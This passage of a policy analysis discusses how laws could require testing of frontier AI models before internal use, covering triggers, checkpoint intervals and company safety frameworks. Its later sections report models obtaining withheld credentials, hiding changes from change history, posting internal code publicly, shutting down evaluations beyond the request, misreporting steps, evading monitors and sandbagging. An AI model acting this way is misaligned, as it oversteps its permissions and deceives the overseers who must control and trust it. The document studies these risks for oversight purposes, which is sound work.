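Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption would be very large if it covered AI research automation. Pistillo thinks it generally does not, because Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production as product research. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, while finding ways to use AI chips more efficiently would be product research.

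The analogy has problems, several of which Pistillo acknowledges. Scale is a poor test of what counts as science, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but unrelated to product development. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is not a clear test either, because a new learning method might begin as general research and later become the basis of the company's next model. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that speeding up commercial model development should not be exempt, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's paper, so their agreement is not independent support.

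A company might also avoid the act by limiting where it uses a new model. Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how regulators will interpret "in the Union". If a company kept the model away from its European offices, the act might apply only when the model's output reached those offices.

### Three ways to start a duty

Part of the problem is that internal use may have no clear starting point. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work, gaining permissions and connections to other systems along the way. A law therefore needs a trigger, an event or threshold that starts the duty. Kwon and Casper discuss triggers based on what a model does, how much computation it uses and what it can do.

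A function-based trigger starts a duty when the model begins a certain kind of work. Kwon and Casper suggest three signs: the company relies on the model for consequential work, the model has access to sensitive infrastructure, or it runs with reduced safeguards. Charnock and colleagues wrote their list of privileged tasks for reporting, but a law could also use it as a trigger. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would delay the use of new models for AI research, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *RTFB*.

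This kind of trigger follows the risk closely, but regulators have to rely largely on the company's account of what its models do. A company could describe everyday work as an experiment. It could also have an employee approve each of an agent's changes to the training code without really checking them, then claim that the agent was only giving advice. A list of tasks will also miss dangerous work that nobody thought to include.

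A mechanical trigger depends on a measurable quantity. One example is the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it measures the computation used to train a model, so it does not show whether anyone is using the model. Kwon and Casper suggest a trigger based on cumulative inference compute, the total computation used to run a model. They think this would be harder for companies to game than a description of the model's work. It would also limit how much a company could run a model before meeting the law's security and safety requirements.

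An example with invented numbers shows which uses such a threshold would cover. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter to process one token (a word or part of a word), so a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would need about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. If the threshold were 10^24 operations, the duty would start after 5 × 10^11 tokens. Twenty testers, each using ten million tokens a day, would reach that total in 2,500 days. If the company ran 10,000 agents at the same rate, they would reach it in five days.

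Computation is a weak test because it measures the amount of use and not the danger. An employee could get help with a biological weapon using a tiny fraction of the threshold, while an office assistant that summarises meetings might eventually exceed it. Companies could also exploit the counting rules. Kwon and Casper note that one internal system can give rise to many variants. If the count restarted for each one, a company could keep every variant below the threshold. A law would also have to decide whether to count the huge numbers of practice attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. Counting them might trigger the duty before staff had used the model at all, but if they were excluded, a company could label ordinary work as training to keep it out of the count.

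A capability trigger starts a duty when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Kwon and Casper's examples include sophisticated deception and advanced abilities in biology or chemistry. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require large developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but let the developers choose the levels. Those thresholds can be very high. Google's 2025 framework, which Pistillo quotes, includes one for a model that could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at a similar cost. A model below that threshold could still do a lot of damage if it had access to the right code.

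Kwon and Casper warn that companies might train their models to pass the tests. A company could also put little effort into elicitation or delay the test, and the model itself might detect that it is being tested and underperform. If the duty to test starts only when a test has revealed a dangerous ability, a company can avoid the duty by never running the test. A capability trigger therefore needs a separate rule that requires the first test.

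The triggers also differ in how much warning they give. A company usually decides in advance what work to give a model, so a function trigger can require a test before that work starts. Cumulative inference compute passes a threshold only after the model has been running for a while, so a trigger based on it suits a rule that allows limited early use better than one that prohibits any use before testing.

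### Four hard cases

The table shows how each kind of trigger would treat four situations in which it is unclear whether a duty should begin.

| Case | Function | Inference compute | Demonstrated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small test group | Usually no, but yes if safeguards are reduced | Usually no, unless the group runs many agents | Only once a test finds the ability |
| A coding agent used by all staff | Yes | Yes, after a period of use | Only if the agent reaches the threshold |
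| A model that only generates training data | Yes, if the rule covers this work | Yes, for a large dataset | Often no |
| A released model with wider permissions inside | Yes, if the permissions reach sensitive systems | Depends on whether public use counts | Often no |

Any law that requires testing before internal use must still let somebody use the model to test it. A function trigger allows this, because the company doesn't yet rely on the model's work during testing. But reduced safeguards are one of Kwon and Casper's signs, so experts testing a helpful-only version would trigger the duty immediately. That may be reasonable for a duty to restrict access and keep records, but it makes no sense for a duty to finish the same tests before anyone uses the model. The number of people in the group is also a poor guide to the risk, because each person can run many agents. The test that led to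 the Hugging Face break-in involved more than a thousand.

The coding agent is an easier case, because all the staff use it and the company presumably relies on it, which surely counts as using it "extensively" under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The start date is less clear. If one team starts in January, a second joins in February and everyone has access by March, a company could plausibly choose any of those dates. A threshold for inference compute would fix the date, although the agent might have been editing important code for weeks by then. A capability trigger could miss the agent if it was no better than models already on sale.

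A model that only generates training data may have no human users and no access to sensitive systems, since another program can pass its output to the next model. But a hidden flaw in that output could spread to every model trained on it. Charnock and colleagues explicitly include this work, while a rule based only on permissions would not cover it. A threshold based on inference compute works well for large datasets. With the invented numbers above, generating a trillion tokens would use twice the threshold. But the threshold would not cover a small dataset carefully designed to change how a model behaves.

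The EU's position is also most doubtful in this case. Pistillo accepts that an internal general-purpose model remains outside the act if the company neither builds it into a system nor releases it. A company could argue that a simple program that sends prompts to a model and saves the answers hardly counts as a system under the act. It could also argue that generating training data is part of developing the next model.

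The definitions differ most when a company gives a released model wider permissions. Apollo's definition excludes this case because customers can use the model too, while Charnock and colleagues' includes it if the permissions are for privileged work. For example, a company might let a model it already sells change the code that trains its successor. The weights are the same, so the model would probably get the same score on a test of its abilities. A count of inference compute would not detect the change either. If it included customers' use, a popular model would have passed the threshold long before, and if it covered only internal use, the new permission would not change the total.

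A function trigger would work here if it applied to each significant new use, not only the first. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report every new privileged use, even when they believe their existing safety case, the structured argument that the model is acceptably safe, already covers it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover risks from this kind of use because they also apply to internal use of released models. But they do not clearly require a new review when a company widens the permissions of a model that its staff already use extensively.

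Function is therefore the best main trigger for a duty to test before internal use, because it covers most of these cases and gives the company notice. It still needs an exception for the small test group, with limits so that a company can't keep a model "in testing" indefinitely. A cap on inference compute would be most useful here. A law could let a company test a new model in an isolated environment, with a fixed amount of computation, before the full duties began. The cap would stop a company from running a model on a large scale for months and calling it a test, though it would not make the tests themselves safe.

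## Testing at intervals during training and after later changes

A testing duty that starts when staff first use a model would not cover theft or sandbox escapes during training, but a duty to test checkpoints would start earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted checkpoint testing at fixed intervals in 2023 and 2024, and all three have since dropped the intervals. A law could require them, but it would run into some of the same problems.

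### From forecast to pause

Anthropic (2023) described the procedure in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In outline, it works like this:

1. Before training, the company forecasts what the model will be able to do.
2. It defines a dangerous level of ability and sets an alarm at a lower level. The distance between the two is the safety margin.
3. During training, it saves a checkpoint each time the model has advanced by a set amount.
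4. Testers elicit the checkpoint's abilities, often after extra training that makes it follow instructions and stops it refusing.
5. They compare the results with the alarm level.
6. If the model is below that level, training continues. If not, the company adds stronger safeguards or pauses until it has them.

Anthropic's forecasts, which were not commitments, gave executives and the board an estimate of how likely the next model was to reach a dangerous level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives a practical reason for making such forecasts: some safeguards, such as stronger security, take a long time to build, so a company that waits for a bad test result may be too late. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company policies, a company estimates how much training computation would take a model past the company's thresholds. It does this using scaling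 laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it.

Anthropic made its tests easy to trigger because the warning has to come early. It planned to measure whether a model could operate on its own by using tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the warning. Anthropic reasoned that if a model succeeds 10% of the time, someone can probably improve it. The test could still miss such a model by chance, since a model with exactly a 10% success rate would fail all ten tries about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

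If a test triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test was too sensitive. If so, the company would write a better test and update its policy before continuing. If the model was close to the dangerous level of capability, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and protected the weights accordingly. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

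### How often to test

The early policies measured a model's progress in effective compute, which adjusts training computation for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tripling both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms increases effective compute by a factor of nine.

Anthropic originally planned to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

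The number of tests during a training run follows from the interval. Suppose a company tests after every k-fold increase, and the finished model will have R times the effective compute of the last model it tested. The tests fall at k, k², k³ and so on, so their number is log R / log k, rounded down. If the last one falls exactly at the end of the run, it coincides with the test of the finished model, so there is one fewer interim test. For R = 100, the early intervals give these results:

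| Interval | Effective compute at each test, relative to the last tested model | Interim tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 4, 16, 64 | 3 |
| 6x (Google DeepMind) | 6, 36 | 2 |

If the run takes 100 days and effective compute builds up steadily, the middle column also shows the days on which the tests fall. A company using the 6x interval would run its last interim test on day 36 and then train for another 64 days. The 2x interval would require four tests in the first 16 days, and a careful test of one checkpoint might not be finished before the next test was due. Real runs are less regular, and Anthropic warned that performance may not grow in proportion to compute in the middle of training.

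The safety margin has to be larger than the interval between tests. Anthropic aimed for a 6x margin, so the alarm would go off when the model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, a checkpoint falls just short of triggering the alarm. By the next test, the model's effective compute has quadrupled, so it needs only another 1.5x (6 ÷ 4) to reach the dangerous level. Training can continue during the test, but the result has to arrive before effective compute grows by that 1.5x. In the 100-day run, testers would have two days to get the result of the test on day 4, eight days for the test on day 16 and 32 days for the test on day 64.

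Google DeepMind's plan left less room for error. The online critique *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* notes that the company wanted a margin of at least 6x, the same as its testing interval. With a margin of exactly 6x, a model could reach the dangerous level just as the next test began. The critique also objects that Google DeepMind described its interval as an aim and did not commit to it.

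### What happened to the fixed intervals

Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, according to an October 2024 entry in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the extra days had allowed better elicitation. It extended the limit to six months so that testers would not have to rush, and kept the 4x interval.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect in February 2026. The July 2026 version commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months and sets no testing interval based on effective compute. The reports must include test results for all its public models and for any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses significantly more risk than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish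 an analysis within 30 days. The policy therefore still sets deadlines, but they are for publication. It does not require Anthropic to test a model at any particular point in training, although the company did test several checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the company no longer thought it made sense to stop if less careful rivals kept going. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would probably not keep. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

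Checkpoint testing under any voluntary policy involves a serious conflict of interest. The company writes the test, decides how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities, and suffers the consequences of a bad result. Testing more often gives the company more warnings, but also more occasions when it has a reason not to find a problem.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a replacement for the company's 2023 policy. The new policy's rules on timing, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, no longer refer to a 2x increase. They cover frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and major changes to how it deploys an existing model. OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This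 saves work when a model is clearly harmless, but if the forecast is too low, OpenAI may skip the test that would have shown the mistake.

Google DeepMind replaced its 6x interval with a looser intention to test its strongest models regularly. Version 3.0 of its framework requires a risk assessment for a new model's first external deployment, and another if a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. The company looks for such changes with automated tests, which it may run when it finishes a stage of training. According to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1, published in April 2026, still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

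Some other companies set firmer timetables. According to the March 2025 edition of the same METR survey, Microsoft's policy calls for a first round of tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and at least every six months. The South Korean company Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Amazon says it tests during training but gives no interval.

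### Why compute is a poor clock

Effective compute worked reasonably well as a measure when most of a model's ability came from pretraining. Anthropic tracked it partly through loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But a company can make a model much more useful without improving its loss, by training it to carry out long tasks, giving it tools, or letting it reason for longer before it answers.

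Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of such gains in a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each improvement, they asked how much more training compute would have raised a model's score by the same amount. Most of the improvements they examined were equivalent to more than a 5x increase, and some to more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A single improvement could therefore take a model past Anthropic's 4x interval while barely changing its training compute. The benchmarks and models in the paper are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

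Longer reasoning makes the problem worse because it can improve a model's performance without changing the model. Charlie Snell and colleagues, whose work METR cited in arguing for better forecasts, found that on some mathematics problems, extra computation while answering let a small model beat one 14 times its size. If a company tested the small model with short answers and raised its reasoning limit a month later, its count of training compute would stay the same.

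OpenAI's 2023 policy included a similar hypothetical case. Staff discover a much better prompting technique and use it to predict that a model still in training will reach a critical level of hacking ability within six months. OpenAI would then stop developing the model until it had sufficient safeguards. In this example, new knowledge about elicitation triggers the response, even though the model has not reached another compute interval.

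To account for cheap improvements, Anthropic's early policy counted an ability as present if someone could bring it out with techniques costing less than 1% of what the original training cost. The policy also added the time limit because, as Anthropic later explained, the company had no good way to measure such improvements.

Fixed time limits between tests also have a weakness, because progress may speed up. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example, it triples in six months. If progress doubles in speed, the ninefold growth takes only six months. A six-month limit would then allow more than one and a half fourfold increases in effective compute, rather than less than one. Compute and time are therefore more useful together than either is alone, but neither measures what a new tool or permission lets a model do.

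### How well early results predict the finished model

Companies can forecast loss very well. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also used models trained with a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. On a separate reasoning test, scores had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

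Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast because they often require many steps in a row. If a cyberattack has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. Real attacks are more forgiving because a model can often retry a step, but modest, predictable improvements on each step can still produce what looks like a sudden jump in ability, even when loss follows a smooth trend.

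One way to predict such a jump is to train a weaker model on the task itself. In another 2024 paper, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues took models that performed no better than chance on a task, trained them on examples and used the results to predict when larger models would start to succeed without that training. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That factor of four happens to match Anthropic's old interval. However, the tasks were ordinary language and mathematics benchmarks, which are much simpler than building a weapon or sabotaging research.

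In its October 2024 review of its own policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the 6x safety margin. It could not predict with confidence how much ability a 6x increase would add, so it relied on past observations and rough estimates. The company thought this posed little risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but it expected it might need better predictions later.

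The same review disclosed that some of the tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic described the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models as low. But an employee who worked on testing the company's safety procedures wrote in the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability. The employee added that this probably didn't matter because the models were so far below the thresholds. That defence gets weaker as models approach the thresholds, when accurate results matter most.

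None of these figures measures how well a test of a checkpoint predicts the same test on the finished model. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 started from smaller models, and Snell's also used separate models. A checkpoint from a large run is different because it hasn't finished training, and the remaining stages may teach it to use tools or work for hours on one task. Anthropic's biology tests of a helpful-only Mythos Preview checkpoint are closer to the comparison needed, but the company compared that checkpoint with the final model only on automated scores. Companies could answer much of this question by publishing the results for both the checkpoint and the finished model with each new model.

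### Retesting after later changes

Training can continue after a company starts to use or sell a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 1.2 of the Code calls for lighter tests, such as automated ones, at suitable points throughout a model's life. The company chooses these points and can base them on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, inference compute or what the model can do in its surroundings. If the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely.

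Measure 1.2 also requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and again when, under Measure 7.6, the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The cause could be further post-training, a new tool, more inference compute, a new use or a serious incident. It could also be a better testing method, which might show that the earlier result was wrong even though the model had not changed. When a company deliberately makes such a change to a model on the market, it must finish the assessment before customers get the changed version. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

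This list covers most of what a compute interval would miss. Another part of the Code, which METR quotes, requires companies to act before they continue development if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Companies could therefore have to act on a forecast before a model fails any test. But Measure 7.6 covers updates to a report that companies first have to produce when they put the model on the market, so it does less for a model that stays inside the company.

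Kwon and Casper object that companies decide for themselves which changes are material. This matters especially for internal systems, which change gradually and have no release dates or customers who need a stable version.

Many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a test. Suppose a company makes ten changes to a model, each of which improves it as much as a 15% increase in effective compute. No single change seems material, but together they amount to about a 4x increase (1.15^10 ≈ 4.05). Staff who compare each version only with the one before will never see more than a 15% difference, whereas if they compare it with the last fully tested version, the tenth change will trigger a new full test.

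Anthropic's second policy, since replaced, handled gradual changes well. It measured the 4x increase from the last model that had been comprehensively assessed, and its six-month limit covered fine-tuning and elicitation improvements as they accumulated. The current policy also compares an internal model with all the models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. But the 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic determines that the new model's risks are significantly greater, so a slow or lenient judgment delays the analysis.

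SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide a partial safeguard through quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines which changes require a new disclosure between summaries. A quarterly summary could reveal a gradual increase in risk if the company retests the model and compares it with the right earlier version. A better rule would require the company to record every significant change since the last full test, including new tools and permissions, and to retest the model when the combined effect of those changes passes a set level. The company would have to test the changes together, because a tool that adds little to a model with a short time limit may add a lot when the model can work for days.

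### What an earlier warning costs

The computation for the tests themselves is relatively cheap. Anthropic's first policy allowed roughly $1,000 of computation for each attempt at an autonomy task and listed five example tasks. With ten attempts at each task, one round would cost at most about $50,000. Six rounds during a training run would cost up to about $300,000, a small sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model. This estimate excludes fine-tuning each checkpoint, and current tests can run for much longer.

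Staff time is scarcer. Biologists and security specialists cannot repeat a long trial every time a model's effective compute doubles, and Anthropic's missed deadline suggests that even testing every three months can take time away from developing better tests. Anthropic's first policy offered a sensible compromise, in which models first took an automated test that needed little staff time, and only those that did well went on to the longer trial. This works if a capable model is unlikely to fail the first test by accident. A company that used a multiple-choice test to screen for hacking ability might overlook a model that is poor at answering questions but good at breaking into computers.

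Testing need not delay training if the safety margin is wide enough for training to continue during the tests. Pausing training would cost far more than the tests themselves. If a training cluster cost a hypothetical $2 million a day, a two-week pause would cost $28 million. Some pauses would result from false alarms. A wider margin makes false alarms more common but makes it less likely that the model will become dangerous before anyone notices.

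A more serious risk is false reassurance. An unfinished model may fail a test for a dangerous ability because it hasn't yet learned to use the tools or because it refuses, and evaluation awareness can also distort the result. An early test may be worse than none if the company still relies on the result two months later. If a checkpoint shows a dangerous ability, the finished model will probably have it too, so the result is a good reason to strengthen security at once, but a negative result is only weak evidence about the model after more training. Results from tests of behaviour are less durable, whether or not they find a fault, because later training can remove faults or create them.

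Checkpoint tests are therefore more useful for catching problems early than for showing that the finished model is safe. Anthropic lost three days of training when it found that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and it would have lost more if it had found the problem at the end. A legal duty could aim for the same benefit by requiring automated tests at each 2x or 4x increase and at the end of each training stage, with a time limit and expert tests for models near a threshold. Unlike a statutory limit on capability growth, such a rule would only determine when a company has to test. An early result should count towards permission to use the finished model only if the company has shown that it still holds. The most informative test would still come late in training, once the model has its tools and most of its skills, and by then staff may already want to use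 it.

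## Testing before a model is put to work inside the company

A law could require a company to test a nearly finished model just before its staff start to rely on it, while the company can still keep the model away from its code and training systems. METR regards testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as the minimum. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview in February 2026 by also reviewing the model's behaviour, but missed the conduct that later worried the company most.

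### How the test would work

METR's minimum leaves open what should happen once the results are in. A fuller rule might have five steps:

1. The company chooses one version of the model to test, and records the tools, instructions and safeguards that staff will get with it.
2. A small group tests what the model can do and how it behaves.
3. A named person or committee reads the results and decides in writing whether staff may use the model.
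4. The company opens access in tiers, starting with a few closely monitored teams.
5. It tests the model again before giving it wider permissions, such as the right to change training code.

The first step is hard because companies keep adjusting their models. In its answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, Google DeepMind said it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its last safety tests and its release. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Models change even faster during internal use, so companies might run only a short automated check on each new version and a full test once the changes add up.

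The second step should cover behaviour as well as capability, because a model might be no more capable than one already on sale but have begun to hide its mistakes. Testing behaviour alone is not enough either, since Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest.

For the third step, the decision-maker needs something definite to approve. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write down why a model is safe to use internally whenever it is substantially more capable or riskier than earlier models. Someone else can then check that argument against what happened.

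Tiers reduce the burden of testing, because the slowest tests can wait until a model is about to get its most sensitive permissions. The Future of Life Institute's survey of companies already distinguishes "development access", where only the teams testing or improving a model can use it, from "broad deployment", where many teams use it for normal work. A law could add a monitored pilot between these two levels and a further tier for agents that work unattended on important systems.

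### Anthropic's 24-hour review

The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a new step for Anthropic, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls it an important but overlooked detail. Anthropic kept the first usable version out of Claude Code, its coding agent, and other internal tools that would have let the model act by itself. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time:

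- They put the model through a large set of simulated situations. They also ran a version whose internal activity they had altered to make it less likely to suspect a test.
- They measured how well it could evade safeguards and how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down.
- They checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities.
- They gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents, and monitored its responses.
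- They reviewed its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, on which much of its other security depends.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before they let staff use the model as an agent.

The testers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal the weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about malicious instructions that someone had placed in its system prompt.

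Other findings were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do much more reasoning without writing it down, which made hidden planning more plausible. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic judged these results acceptable, which may have been reasonable. But a legal duty would need to specify in advance which results should keep a model out of use, because a team that wants to proceed can find reasons to accept almost any mixed result.

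Much worse behaviour appeared once staff were using early versions for real work. In several cases the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld. It once took steps to keep its changes out of a project's change history, and another time it posted internal code on a public website. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

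Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The review's main conclusion therefore held up, but it had not shown how much damage the model could do while trying to finish a task. Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use these versions.

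In a later retrospective, Anthropic gave several reasons for this. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred. The small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and because they had only 24 hours, they concentrated on the most blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that they should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint to fix any problems. It still thought the exercise was worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the software that its agents use.

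That promise does not show that every later Claude model had the same review. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Anthropic's alignment work on Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, lists behavioural audits and a review of pilot use inside the company, but no separate test period before internal use, although a short summary could easily omit one. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which the model worked around safeguards, so whatever tests came first, the company was still finding problems after staff had begun to use the model.

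### What other developers require

OpenAI's current framework, from April 2025, requires extra safeguards during development if a model has reached, or is likely to reach, the highest risk level, Critical. This applies even if OpenAI never releases the model. OpenAI has also said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. But it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had no models at that level, so this rule would not have delayed internal use of any model it had then.

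OpenAI tests for some internal risks. For GPT-5.5, it had the new model respond to real traffic from its internal coding agents, with a simulator in place of the tools. It concluded that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the inclination or the autonomy to steal its own weights or sabotage research. Even so, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before rather than after broad internal access.

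Delaney and colleagues quote version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which gives examples of protections for "high-stakes internal deployments" where a model might undermine human control. In April 2026, version 3.1 expanded the framework's coverage of misalignment. Outside testers checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would sabotage AI research, using scenarios that imitated such research inside the company. This is the right kind of test, but its value as a safeguard depends on whether the results arrive before staff start using the model for research.

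Meta's April 2026 framework requires a preliminary assessment before a "controlled deployment". If it shows materially more risk than earlier assessments did, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before it proceeds. This comes close to the rule described above if pilot use by Meta's own staff counts as a controlled deployment. But the framework also replaced an instruction to stop at the highest risk level with one to continue development with safeguards.

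Other companies have weaker rules. xAI has a framework from August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of the framework's thresholds to a decision about deployment. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no public safety framework, although all four have signed general safety commitments. Mistral signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which call for a risk assessment before a company deploys a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company can decide for itself whether use by its own staff counts as deployment under those commitments.

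### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's survey asks companies whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment, and what testing they require before such deployment. Five of the eight companies the institute assessed in winter 2025 responded, according to Fortune (2025), but two of the five left the timing question blank. The table combines the timing answers in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with the answers on required testing from its summer 2025 survey.

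| Company | When outside tests took place (winter 2025) | Testing required for broad internal use (summer 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After broad internal deployment | Referred to its framework, which adds safeguards at the Critical level |
| xAI | Before | No formal requirements |
| Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI | Partly before | Formal requirements, less strict than for release |
| Anthropic | No answer | No answer |
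| Google DeepMind | No answer | No answer |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No answer | No answer |

xAI gave the strongest answer on timing but the weakest on requirements. If both were accurate, it tested early by choice and could have stopped whenever it liked. It also did not name its outside testers, so nobody else could easily check the claim. Z.ai's "partly" meant that all outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came first. But the only outside tester Z.ai named was a Chinese government-linked academy that looked at "general safety issues", so it is unclear how much testing for scheming there was.

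The survey question covers only tests by outsiders, so OpenAI's answer of "after" doesn't show how much testing the company itself did before its staff began using GPT-5. A company that tested a model thoroughly itself and then brought in outsiders would also have to answer "after".

Five of nine companies responded to the 2026 survey: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On timing, OpenAI again answered "after", one other company answered "before", and the other three did not answer. One company, probably Z.ai, had formal testing requirements that were less strict than its requirements for release.

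When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about required testing, the company chose none of the standard answers and explained its thinking instead. It said strong hacking ability could remove an obstacle that had kept models from stealing their own weights or sabotaging research, so it was speeding up its work on tests and safeguards for internal use. It also described a monitor that reads the full record of its standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

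These are companies' own accounts, and most companies avoided the most useful question. The accounts show that practice varies and that at least one leading developer has repeatedly completed outside tests only after broad internal use, but they do not show that earlier outside tests made internal use safer.

### What a pass can show

A realistic test gives a model some of the access that makes it dangerous. Anthropic limited this danger by keeping Mythos Preview away from its agent tools during the review, but that also made the test less realistic. Replaying old requests partly solves this problem, because the model gets real tasks without control of real systems. But when the model does something the original agent did not, the old record contains no response to that action, so testers have to simulate one. OpenAI checked its simulator against records of what originally happened, but a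 simulator is likely to be least reliable when a model does something unusual.

A short test is also likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 sessions. A test with 2,300 sessions, the size of Anthropic's main simulated test of Mythos Preview, would have about a 21% chance of catching the behaviour (1 − 0.9999^2,300 ≈ 0.21). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 sessions. If staff then ran 100,000 sessions a month, they could expect about ten incidents a month. For a 95% chance of catching behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions, the test would need about three million sessions.

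Testers can improve these odds by creating situations that make bad behaviour more likely, for example by pressing a model to steal its own weights. This works best for dangers they have already thought of. Anthropic tested for theft of the weights and found nothing alarming, but the model's worst conduct was taking reckless shortcuts during long, ordinary tasks.

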